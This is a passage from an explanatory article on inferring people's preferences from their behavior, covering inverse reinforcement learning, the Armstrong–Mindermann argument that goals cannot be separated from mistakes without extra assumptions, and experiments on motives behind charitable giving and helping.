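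An observer can learn more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If people always choose the better clip, the observer learns the order of the clips but not how far apart they are. If people make more mistakes when the clips are close in value, the observer can estimate the distance from the error rate. Under the usual formula, with its noise setting at 1, someone picks a clip worth 1 more about 73% of the time and a clip worth 2 more about 88% of the time. Skalse and colleagues warn that this method depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on being able to repeat each question indefinitely.

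Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally are among the least informative kinds of data Skalse and colleagues studied. In the park example, the reward for staying at home could be 0 or −1,000 and the person would set out either way. Combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. Within one environment, however, most kinds leave similar ambiguities, so the researchers suggest combining data from several environments instead.

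### How IRL methods choose one answer

Most IRL programs return a single reward function, so they need a rule for choosing among those that fit. Ng and Russell used a maximum-margin rule, which picks the reward function that makes the observed action better than the next-best one by the largest total amount across all states. The rule also limits the size of the rewards, since otherwise scaling them up would always increase the margin.

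Suppose the rewards for home and the park must lie between −1 and 1. Choosing the park beats choosing home by 0.9(*y* − *x*) in both states. This margin is largest when the reward is 1 for the park and −1 for home, so the program returns those rewards, which imply that the person loves the park as much as they hate home.

Ng and Russell also added a penalty on the total size of the rewards to favor simple reward functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. In this example, raising the park's reward by 1 or lowering home's by 1 adds 1.8 to the total margin. The researcher chooses the penalty. At 1.7 per unit of reward, the program gives the same extreme answer as before. At 1.9, it returns zero for both places, implying that the person cares about neither, even though the person's behavior hasn't changed.

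Maximum-entropy methods start from averages, such as how much time a person spends walking and in the park. Many policies could produce the same averages, so the methods select the most random one, which assumes as little as possible about anything else. A later version, maximum causal entropy, takes into account that an agent can't know in advance how chance events will turn out. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

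The rule determines which behavior to predict but may not determine the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights stay undetermined wherever some combination of features amounts to potential shaping. If no combination does, the weights are unique, but only because the researcher left out features that would have allowed other explanations. Cao and colleagues add that the original maximum-entropy model implicitly treats every state as equally valuable, which is the same as assuming that the person is myopic rather than planning ahead.

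Adversarial IRL tries to learn the potential instead of assuming there is none. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behavior from a program's imitation, while the program learns to fool the classifier. The classifier's score has one term for the reward and another for the potential, and training is meant to separate them. Kang shows that even perfect training in a deterministic environment recovers only the log of the expert's choice probabilities. Recovering the reward from these requires assuming that it depends only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that the states are suitably connected and covered by the data.

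Bayesian methods begin with a prior probability for each reward function and update it on the observed behavior. The update can't change the odds between reward functions that predict the same behavior, as with the motives for giving 20 dollars at the door. Suppose the prior treats the four rewards in the park example as independent and normally distributed around zero, with equal spread. With unlimited data, the most probable reward function is the one with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the behavior. For the person in the second park table, this reward function assigns −0.12 to setting out, −1.01 to staying at home, 1.39 to staying in the park and −0.25 to leaving. It predicts that they would set out 71% of the time if the path were closed, which doesn't match any row of the table.

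A different prior would give a different answer. That is reasonable if the prior reflects real knowledge, for instance that most people find a long walk tiring. But then the answer comes from the knowledge about walking, and the behavior only rules out reward functions that don't fit it. A Bayesian can also show how much is still uncertain by reporting the full range of reward functions that remain probable, instead of only the most probable one.

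No selection rule can identify the reward from behavior alone. Two people with the original and shaped rewards from the first park example would behave identically, so a program given only their behavior would return the same answer for both. Since their rewards differ, that answer would be wrong for at least one of them. It may still be useful, for example to someone who only wants a robot to copy the route both people take.

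Some researchers therefore try to describe the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behavior. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several demonstrators who may all fall short of the best policy. They assume the observer knows a limit on how far short each one falls. Each demonstrator's behavior rules out the rewards under which that demonstrator would exceed the limit, so adding demonstrators can shrink the remaining set but not enlarge it.

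Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for a new demonstrator to shrink the set. Suppose the earlier demonstrators tried 20 combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 30% of their discounted time on others. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator falls short of optimal by less than 0.3/20 = 0.015, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. But a reward function that gives every combination the same reward always stays in the set, so Kim and colleagues needed further rules to avoid choosing it when training a program.

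## When the person may be making mistakes

Most methods described so far assume that the observer knows the person's planner. Real observers rarely do, so they have to infer from the same actions both what the person wants and how well the person pursues it.

Suppose Irene plays chess with her grandson every Sunday and loses nine games out of ten. She may be trying to win but playing badly, or she may be losing on purpose because she likes to see him happy.

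### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the full policy. Irene's observer knows the rules of chess and the move she would play in every possible position, so the observer could learn nothing from another game.

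Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including *R*. Irene's games are therefore consistent with a wish to win, a wish to lose or a wish to keep her knights on dark squares, if each wish is paired with a suitable planner.

Conversely, the theorem shows that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Irene's behavior thus rules out planners that could never produce it, but no reward functions. Behavior revealed more when the planner was known and rational, because someone who always chose the park had to find it at least as rewarding as home.

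Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The theorem is unsurprising on its own, since it allows any planner, however absurd. It is interesting only if reasonable ways of excluding absurd planners fail.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a helper who has seen only Irene's games can whisper moves to her. How badly could the helper serve her? The measure is regret, the value she loses because the helper follows one policy instead of the best one for her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

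max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

Here π is the helper's policy. For any π, some reward function makes the helper's regret at least half the worst regret any policy could have.

Let *R* be the reward function with the widest gap, *M*, between its best and worst policies. Suppose the helper's policy falls short of the best by *a*, which puts it *M* − *a* above the worst. If Irene's true reward function is *R*, the regret is *a*. If it is −*R*, the ranking of policies reverses, and the regret is at least *M* − *a*. Since *a* and *M* − *a* add up to *M*, the regret must be at least *M*/2 in one of the two cases.

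Suppose Irene gets 1 point when a game ends the way she wants and −1 when it doesn't. If a helper makes her win every game but she wanted to lose, she gets 2 points less per game than she could have. If the helper makes her win half the time, she averages 1 point less per game than she could have, whether she wanted to win or lose, and no helper can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

This is a worst case. If a helper is 95% sure that Irene wants to win, making her win every game has an expected loss of only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per game, though the helper can't get that 95% confidence from her games.

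### Five explanations of a losing player

Armstrong and Mindermann construct four pairs to show how strange the compatible pairs can be. Three are "degenerate" pairs built directly from the policy, and the fourth reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function. The table starts with the explanation most people would call reasonable, then applies all four pairs to Irene.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Irene |
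|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | 1 for winning, −1 for losing | She wants to win but misses her grandson's threats |
| Returns her actual moves for any reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and moves by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other | She wants exactly the moves she plays and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other | She hates every move she plays and errs every time |
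| Looks one move ahead, but aims for the opposite of the reward | −1 for winning, 1 for losing | She wants to lose and nearly always succeeds |

The negated pair in the last row produces the same moves because two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so the negative planner flips the reward function before planning. If the reward function is already flipped, this restores the original, and −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). But how well the moves serve Irene depends on her goal. Her average result is −0.8 per game if she wants to win and 0.8 if she wants to lose.

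This isn't quite the same as losing on purpose. A competent player who wanted to lose could leave her queen where her grandson would take it. If Irene instead takes every piece she can, that would be evidence against deliberate, competent losing, but not against the negated pair, which by construction reproduces every move she makes.

### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue that even this very general form of Occam's razor does not identify the reasonable pair.

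Suppose the shortest program for Irene's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy. If that takes 100 bits of extra code, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. The policy can also be used to build the pair in which she wants nothing. If that too takes 100 bits, that pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair. The same reasoning covers the other two degenerate pairs, and the negated pair is about as long as the original because it only adds two sign changes.

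The argument so far is formal, but it assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, so a search for the simplest pair would not return it. They support this conjecture with three informal arguments.

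Human irrationality is complicated. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of how a shopper turns preferences into choices would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that what counts as reasonable depends partly on who is judging. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. People also disagree about the rational answer to some classic puzzles of choice, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Thinkers have long looked for a simple way to separate goals from errors without finding one.

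### The dispute over the intended pair

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to these arguments in 2019. He replied that the reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, because human behavior is complicated too. Suppose Irene's brain contains something like a wish to win (the reward function) and a habit of looking one move ahead (the planner). The shortest program for her moves might then work by applying that planner to that reward function. The degenerate pairs would have to include this program plus a little more, so they would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair.

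A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. Showing that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length therefore doesn't show that Occam's razor favors them.

Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. One could account for the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law listing everything that happens, but physicists don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

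Armstrong answered that the reasonable pair contains information the policy lacks. It implies a bias function, which measures how far each of Irene's decisions falls short of her best option. The degenerate pairs imply trivial bias functions, with either no mistakes or the same mistake in every decision. He compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a photograph and a second, detailed image must be longer than one that unpacks into the same photograph and a blank image, unless the detailed image can be easily worked out from the photograph. Nobody has found an easy way to work out people's biases from their behavior, which Armstrong took as evidence that there isn't one.

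Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. If the shortest program for the behavior already uses the real planner and the real reward function, then specifying the bias function adds almost no complexity. Armstrong granted that this was possible but said it needed support. He also agreed that the paper's claims about degenerate pairs have much stronger formal backing than its claims about the reasonable pair.

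This point is still disputed, though Kokotajlo's hypothesis seems unlikely to be true of people. It requires the brain to divide neatly into one part that sets goals and another that pursues them. If the shortest program for someone's behavior describes a tangle of habits, drives and learned associations, an observer still has to decide which of them count as goals. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor would prove insufficient, but he had set out to show that the paper hadn't established this.

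Armstrong's argument is stronger for the negated pair. A program that looks for the lowest reward need not be longer than one that looks for the highest, and "1 for losing" is as short as "1 for winning". So even if no pair were simpler than the reasonable one, the negated pair could be equally simple.

Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior but lead an AI system to do very different things. Physics theories that make the same predictions don't cause this problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. For preferences, one comment on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. They may want the coffee, or wish they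 could wake up without it. An observer could even count *not* taking heroin as the mistake, because someone who had tried it would probably want more.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that satisfying a person's preferences requires more than a description that predicts well.

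### More data and better predictions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the easiest form of the practical problem, in which we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argued that we still wouldn't know how to extract even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

A perfect copy of Irene would also lose nine games out of ten, so predicting her moves isn't enough to help her play better. A program also has to identify which of her moves are mistakes. Improving its predictions doesn't do this, because it then predicts her mistakes more accurately too.

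In practice, researchers assume a planner, which links what someone wants to what they do, and then infer the reward function. Misspecification is an error in the assumed planner. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described several ways it misleads observers, including one involving procrastination. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how procrastination can lead an observer to the wrong values.

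Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is worth −1 to her on the day she does it, and the finished paper is worth 10 to her on day ten, whenever she writes it. Like many people, she gives too much weight to the present, so anything *D* days away feels 1/(1 + *D*) times as good or bad as it would today. Every morning before day nine, writing today feels like −1, while writing tomorrow feels like only −0.5. The benefit feels the same either way, so she waits. Day nine is her last chance, and the benefit, now a day away, feels like 5, which outweighs the work, so she writes the paper.

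An observer who assumes that Alice plans rationally, and that finishing earlier is at least slightly better, will expect her to write the paper on day one if it is worth writing at all. When she doesn't, the observer concludes that the paper is worth less than 1 to her, although it is worth 10.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case. After Alice had waited six days, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random lapses assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate of how much she cared was almost as uncertain as at the start. A model that allowed for an exaggerated focus on the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

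A wrong model may also predict almost perfectly. Someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100 looks, on 99% of days, like someone who enjoys boring work. A model with the right goal but some wrong details of the plan may predict fewer of the person's actions. If researchers choose between the models by accuracy, they may choose the one that is wrong about what the person wants. The mistake would show up if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because that model would predict that the person keeps doing the boring work.

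Smoking is a harder case. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a reliable treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior across a wide range of situations, but they still think an AI system that cared about his values shouldn't offer him cigarettes. One could disagree about Bob, but more data on his behavior wouldn't settle the disagreement.

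### Which errors an observer can afford

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

| What the observer gets wrong | Effect on the inferred reward function |
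|---|---|
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person takes worse actions | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| The pattern of those lapses, if the best actions are still the most frequent in every state | It still identifies the best policies |
| Whether the person makes lapses at all, when the model assumes perfect planning | No guarantee |
| How much the person discounts the future | It can be badly wrong, however small the error |
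| What the person's actions lead to | It can be badly wrong, however small the error |

Allowing for random lapses helps only when a person's most frequent action is the best one. Irene doesn't meet this condition, because in a position where she overlooks a threat, she may blunder nearly every time. If we model her mistakes only as random lapses, we will wrongly conclude that she wants to blunder.

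A tiny error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only at the discount factor for which it was calculated. In the earlier example, a person loses 1 by walking to the park and gains 1 for each period there. At a discount factor of 0.9, going and staying is worth 8. Shaping the reward with a potential of −1,000 for the park and 0 for home changes the reward for setting out to −901 and the reward for each period in the park to 101. The plan is still worth 8, and a person with this reward behaves exactly like the first.

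If an observer thinks the discount factor is 0.89, the plan is worth about 7 under the original reward but about −84 under the shaped one, so under the shaped reward staying at home is better. Because the two people behave identically, the observer infers the same reward function for both, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They prove that, for any distance below 0.5, an error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward farther than that from the true one.

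But the example depends on someone who loses 901 by setting out for a walk. With a potential of 10 instead of −1,000, the same mistake about discounting would add only about 0.1 per period in the park. The theorem shows that the observer has no guarantee against a large error, but it doesn't show that the error will usually be large. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in behavior can mislead the observer, though they note that their proof depends on people who care very little about anything, which makes the result less worrying. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

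People are often wrong about what their actions will lead to. When they are, an observer who assumes their beliefs are correct has a misspecified model of them. The observer may also be wrong about which options they had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that being wrong about the options is sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

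People do infer one another's motives, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem also applies to human observers, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behavior. These "normative assumptions," as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake.

The most common assumption is that people are roughly rational. This rules out the negated pair when we consider a person's whole life. Under that pair, the person would dislike food, warmth and company but mistakenly seek them out every day, because their planner always aimed at the opposite of what they wanted.

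The assumption is less helpful when applied to a single part of life. If we apply it only to the Sunday games, it suggests that Irene wants to lose, because she nearly always does. It fails in the same way whenever people repeat a mistake, as Alice does when she puts off her paper. Researchers can add procrastination to the model, but they first have to decide that Alice's delay is a mistake and not a preference for working under pressure.

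In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers giving a program a few such decisions as labeled examples. We might tell it that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. In his optimistic scenario, these few examples teach the program enough about preferences to interpret psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written on the subject, and to use it all as evidence.

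In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the program's categories match ours on the examples but differ elsewhere. Biases may have too little in common for the program to group them as we do. Armstrong thinks anchoring resembles a preference for one flavor over another more than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias. Some preferences may also share brain mechanisms with other responses, as moral concern about purity does with disgust. The program would then treat a psychology paper as one more thing a human did, useful for predicting what psychologists write but not for telling preferences from biases. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because the program would still lack a definition that separates the two.

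Experiments could partly settle which scenario is right. Researchers could label some biases, train a program on them, and test it on other kinds. But they would still be testing it against human judgments, and people disagree most about cases like Bob's smoking.

### Learning someone's biases where the goal is known

Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. Rohin Shah and colleagues studied this in 2019. A program is given both the reward function and the behavior in some tasks and learns how the reward function leads to the behavior. It then keeps that planner fixed and infers the unknown reward function in other tasks.

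An observer could offer Irene a cash prize for solving chess puzzles. Suppose her results suggest that she would beat her grandson 70% of the time if she tried. If she were trying, she would then have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of winning at most one game in ten, so the observer would have good reason to think she isn't trying to win on Sundays. If the puzzles instead suggested that she would win 10% of the time, her losses would be what we'd expect from someone trying hard.

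This replaces a guess about Irene's skill with evidence, and it is the most direct answer to the theorem, which depends on the observer knowing nothing about the planner. But it also assumes that the observer is right about the goal in the training tasks, which was difficult even with tennis players, and that the person makes the same mistakes in both settings. Irene may concentrate when solving puzzles for money but chat during the Sunday games. If anchoring affects chocolate more than wine, an observer who learned the planner from people buying wine will misread people buying chocolate.

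Shah and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require known goals. It starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann called this a promising first try. According to Skalse and Abate, however, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps poses significant practical challenges.

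### Relying on a shared psychology

People seem to interpret others by assuming that they plan much as they themselves do. In 2009 the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modeled this as inverse planning. They showed people animations of a figure moving around obstacles toward one of several possible goals, and asked which goal it had. Their model assumed that the figure planned its route more or less efficiently, then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from its movements. The model's answers closely matched people's.

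This shows which assumptions people make, and so which ones a program could use, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. The model counted as a success because its judgments matched the viewers', and an animated figure has no actual goal to check those judgments against.

*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, another post by Armstrong, argues that people can interpret one another because their minds are similar. They use much the same mental processes to interpret others, and they reach similar results when they apply those processes to themselves. So most people would roughly agree on what a person wants, at least in ordinary situations.

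The same mechanism leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. It also fails with other people, for instance when someone imagines that a rival group acts with a single, malicious purpose. Armstrong expects that humans and aliens would misjudge one another however much information they had. This is also a reason for caution about programs, because nothing guarantees that they interpret people the way we do.

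A commenter on the post thought people could learn what a motive is the same way they learn what a doorknob is, from a few clear examples and without special machinery. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas a goal is an interpretation we place on someone. The commenter answered that a new factory worker can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by watching a colleague point out cases and noticing what they have in common. An alien, the commenter argued, could likewise learn what "wants to take a walk" means from labeled examples, and after enough of them could learn what "wants" means in general.

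The commenter is probably right about ordinary cases. If people apply the label "wants a walk" consistently, a program can learn to apply it too, and language models already talk fluently about human motives. But the labels are themselves a normative assumption made by the labelers. They help little when the labelers are unsure, for example, whether a coffee drinker wants the coffee.

### Inferring values from other values

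De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI system should infer some of a person's values from their other values, in order to cover the values that people never get a chance to act on.

He argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure. People want many things because of how they think those things relate to something else they care about. If Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want to catch the flu, an observer who knows what she believes can predict that she'd also favor better ventilation in her office, even if nobody has asked her about it. A list that assigns a separate number to each outcome couldn't be used to predict her view of ventilation until she did something about it.

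The structure can also help an observer choose between explanations of the same act. The observer might learn that Miriam, who gets vaccinated against the flu, also avoids coughing colleagues and washes her hands often. Wanting to avoid the flu would explain all three habits. If she simply enjoyed vaccinations, the other two would each need a separate explanation.

If the observer misreads the values this method starts from, it will infer more wrong values from them, possibly about matters where Miriam's behavior will never correct the mistake. The observer also needs to know her beliefs, since someone equally worried about the flu would oppose ventilation if they thought it spread the disease. People's values can also conflict, as when someone fears the flu but resents being told to open a window.

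Requiring the values to be coherent doesn't rule out the negated pair either. Someone who wanted to catch the flu would have reason to dislike vaccinations, ventilation and hand-washing, so reversing all of Miriam's values gives a set that is just as coherent. The observer has to get the direction of at least one value from elsewhere, for example by assuming that people would rather not be ill. Combined with Miriam's beliefs, that assumption settles the direction of every value that depends on it.

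## Separating motives by changing the situation

Two motives that lead to the same act in one situation may lead to different acts in another, as in the example where a new flu strain made Miriam's vaccination useless. An observer who can change the situation, or wait for it to change, can therefore learn things they could never learn by watching only the original situation.

### An anonymous gift

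We couldn't tell which of three motives led the householder to give 20 dollars at the door. Suppose the charity now leaves an envelope that the householder can return anonymously. A donor who gave to avoid embarrassment has little reason to return it. The chances in the second column are again invented.

| Motive | Chance of an anonymous gift | Probability before | Probability after a gift | Probability after no gift |
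|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Avoids embarrassment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Enjoys giving | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

A gift returned in the envelope nearly rules out embarrassment, and the absence of one makes embarrassment the most likely motive. The envelope hardly helps to distinguish caring about the cause from enjoying giving, because both kinds of donor usually return it. A gift raises the odds in favor of caring about the cause only from 2.5 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1.

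Separating those two motives requires a third situation. Suppose a sponsor promises to bring the charity's income up to a fixed total, whatever anyone else gives. A further gift would then do nothing for the cause, but someone who enjoys giving could still enjoy it. If the chances of an anonymous gift under the three motives are now 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, a second gift changes the probabilities of those motives to about 0.28, 0.02 and 0.70.

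If the householder is right that nobody can trace the envelope, the observer can't trace it either. Researchers usually get around this problem by putting different groups of people in different situations and comparing how many in each group give. They learn roughly how common each motive is, but not which motive a particular donor had.

### Fundraising with advance notice

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) did this in a field experiment, reported in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Between April and October 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting either for a respected local children's hospital or for an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the time of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick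 if they didn't want to be disturbed.

People who like to give should respond to the flyer by staying home, or by mailing a check if they have to be out. People who give only because they find it hard to refuse should avoid the door, and they have no reason to mail anything. The group sizes below come from the trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*.

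| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with a box to tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 3,166 | 3,432 | 1,070 |
| Opened the door | 41% | about 37% | about 32% |
| Gave to the local hospital | 7% | no reduction | about 5% |
| Gave to the out-of-state charity | 5% | no reduction | about 3% |

The drop in giving came entirely from donations of 10 dollars or less. Larger donations rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. Only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online.

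DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that both motives matter and that the evidence for social pressure is stronger. They suggest that the plain flyer left giving unchanged because some willing donors made sure to be home while some reluctant ones made sure to be out. Using a model fitted to the results, they estimate that refusing a solicitor in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the solicitor represented the hospital and $1.44 when the solicitor represented the other charity, and that half of the donors would rather have avoided the solicitor.

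They consider three other explanations. If the flyer had made the charity look less worthy, large donations should have fallen too. If people had wanted to give and merely disliked spending time with a solicitor, some of them should have mailed a check. Finally, people might give to prove to themselves or others that they are generous. That would fit the results if hiding from a solicitor feels less mean than refusing one, although 12% of the households with a box ticked it, which is itself a visible refusal.

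The figures for the box come from only about 30 to 55 gifts, since 1,070 households gave at rates of 3% to 5%. The method may also miss some social pressure. Kőszegi and Rabin's guilty sharer would feel even worse about hiding from the collector, so they would open the door, give, and look like a willing donor. DellaVigna and colleagues also caution that they studied one extra request, and that people may have better motives for the gifts they make every year. Their experiment can't separate caring about the cause from enjoying giving, because both kinds of donor would stay at home.

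### Choosing not to know

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang instead varied what people knew about the effects of their choice. In their basic game, one player chooses either 6 dollars for themselves and 1 dollar for a stranger, or 5 dollars for each. In the second version, a coin toss has secretly decided whether the stranger's two payments are swapped, so taking the 6 dollars may also be best for the stranger. The player can find out for free by clicking a button.

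Someone who cares about what the stranger gets should click the button, but someone who only wants to avoid feeling or looking greedy can take the 6 dollars without finding out what the stranger gets. In the basic game, 74% of players chose the equal split. Only 37% did when the payments were hidden and the players' interests in fact conflicted.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, pointed out that players might have left the button alone because clicking took effort or delayed their payment, or because harming someone by doing nothing seems less bad than harming them by an act. They repeated the experiment with 54 students at Emory University, 27 of whom made the choices. Each had to open one of two folders, marked to reveal or not reveal the stranger's payments, so both options took the same effort and time. The experimenters never knew who had chosen what. When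 the payments were visible, 78% chose the equal split, compared with 22% when they were hidden. These percentages are rough because so few people made choices, but the effort of clicking can't explain the drop.

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, drew on far more data than the original experiment and found a smaller effect. When people could avoid easily available information about how their actions affected others, 40% did so. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had the information, compared with a drop of 37 points in the original experiment.

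Researchers also disagree about why people avoid the information. Some people may be selfish and not care what the folder or button would reveal, and others may not bother to look. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) therefore added a control condition in which no option benefits the player, so anyone who stays ignorant there must have a reason other than protecting their image while taking more money. With 6,421 participants, they found that concern for one's image contributes to avoidance, but substantially less than one might have expected.

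Even "concern for one's image" covers several motives. In *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024), Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues distinguish fear of what others will think, a belief that selfishness is more acceptable in an unclear situation, and a wish to avoid guilt. Any of these could produce the result. In Larson and Capra's version, nobody could connect a choice with a person, which makes fear of others' opinions a less likely explanation but doesn't separate the other two. Changing one feature of a situation separates the motives it affects from those it doesn't, but each group may still contain several.

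### Escape routes and computer partners

Daniel Batson and colleagues used a similar design in 1981 to ask why people help someone in distress. They may want to end the other person's suffering or their own discomfort at watching it, which they can also end by leaving. In the study, 44 women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks, and were then asked whether they would take her place. If they declined, half would have to keep watching and half could leave. To increase empathy, the researchers told half the women in each group that Elaine's values and interests were similar to the women's own.

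Among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% took her place when they couldn't leave and 18% when they could. Among those who thought she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%. The chance to leave greatly reduced helping only where empathy was low, which suggests that the women who felt more empathy wanted to help Elaine herself.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 1987. They proposed that watching someone you feel close to suffer makes you sad, and that helping might relieve the sadness but leaving doesn't. They gave people a placebo and said it would keep their mood from changing for a while, and those with high empathy then helped less. Batson's group replied with an experiment in which people who expected their mood to improve anyway helped just as much. In both experiments, the two explanations predicted different behavior, but the results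 conflicted.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) studied public-goods games with the other human players removed. In these games, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot. In a typical version with four players, each dollar in the pot grows to $1.60 and is divided equally, so the contributor gets back 40 cents. Many people contribute anyway, and many contribute more when others do, which economists had taken as a sign of fairness.

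Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play the same game with computers, and the players knew that no other person would benefit. They divided into the same types, with some matching what the computers put in and others contributing nothing. People who misunderstood how to make the most money contributed more. Players may have brought a habit of cooperation with them from ordinary life, but a habit that also operates when no one else benefits isn't good evidence of concern for the people in the original game.

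### One player in many games

People do something similar when they try to work out what others are like. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes an experiment where participants predicted another player's choices in a long series of games. In each game the player could cooperate or defect, and the payoffs kept changing. Some players were greedy and chose the option with the highest possible payoff, while others were risk-averse and chose the option with the better worst case.

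The following invented payoffs illustrate why a variety of games helps. The player gets 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect.

| Game | Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Payoff for cooperating with a defector | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | 8 | 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 2 | Defects | Defects |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 2 | Cooperates | Defects |
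| Snowdrift game | 12 | 7 | Defects | Cooperates |

An observer who saw only harmony games and prisoner's dilemmas could never tell the two players apart, but a single stag hunt would be enough to distinguish them. Cooperation also reflects different motives in different games. The greedy player cooperates in the stag hunt and defects in the snowdrift game, so an observer who called that player "cooperative" after the first game would wrongly predict cooperation in the second.

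According to Brown University, participants inferred the players' underlying motives and used them to predict behavior in new kinds of games. Participants varied greatly in which motives they considered. The players followed fixed rules, so their motives were more stable than most people's.

### What more environments can and can't reveal

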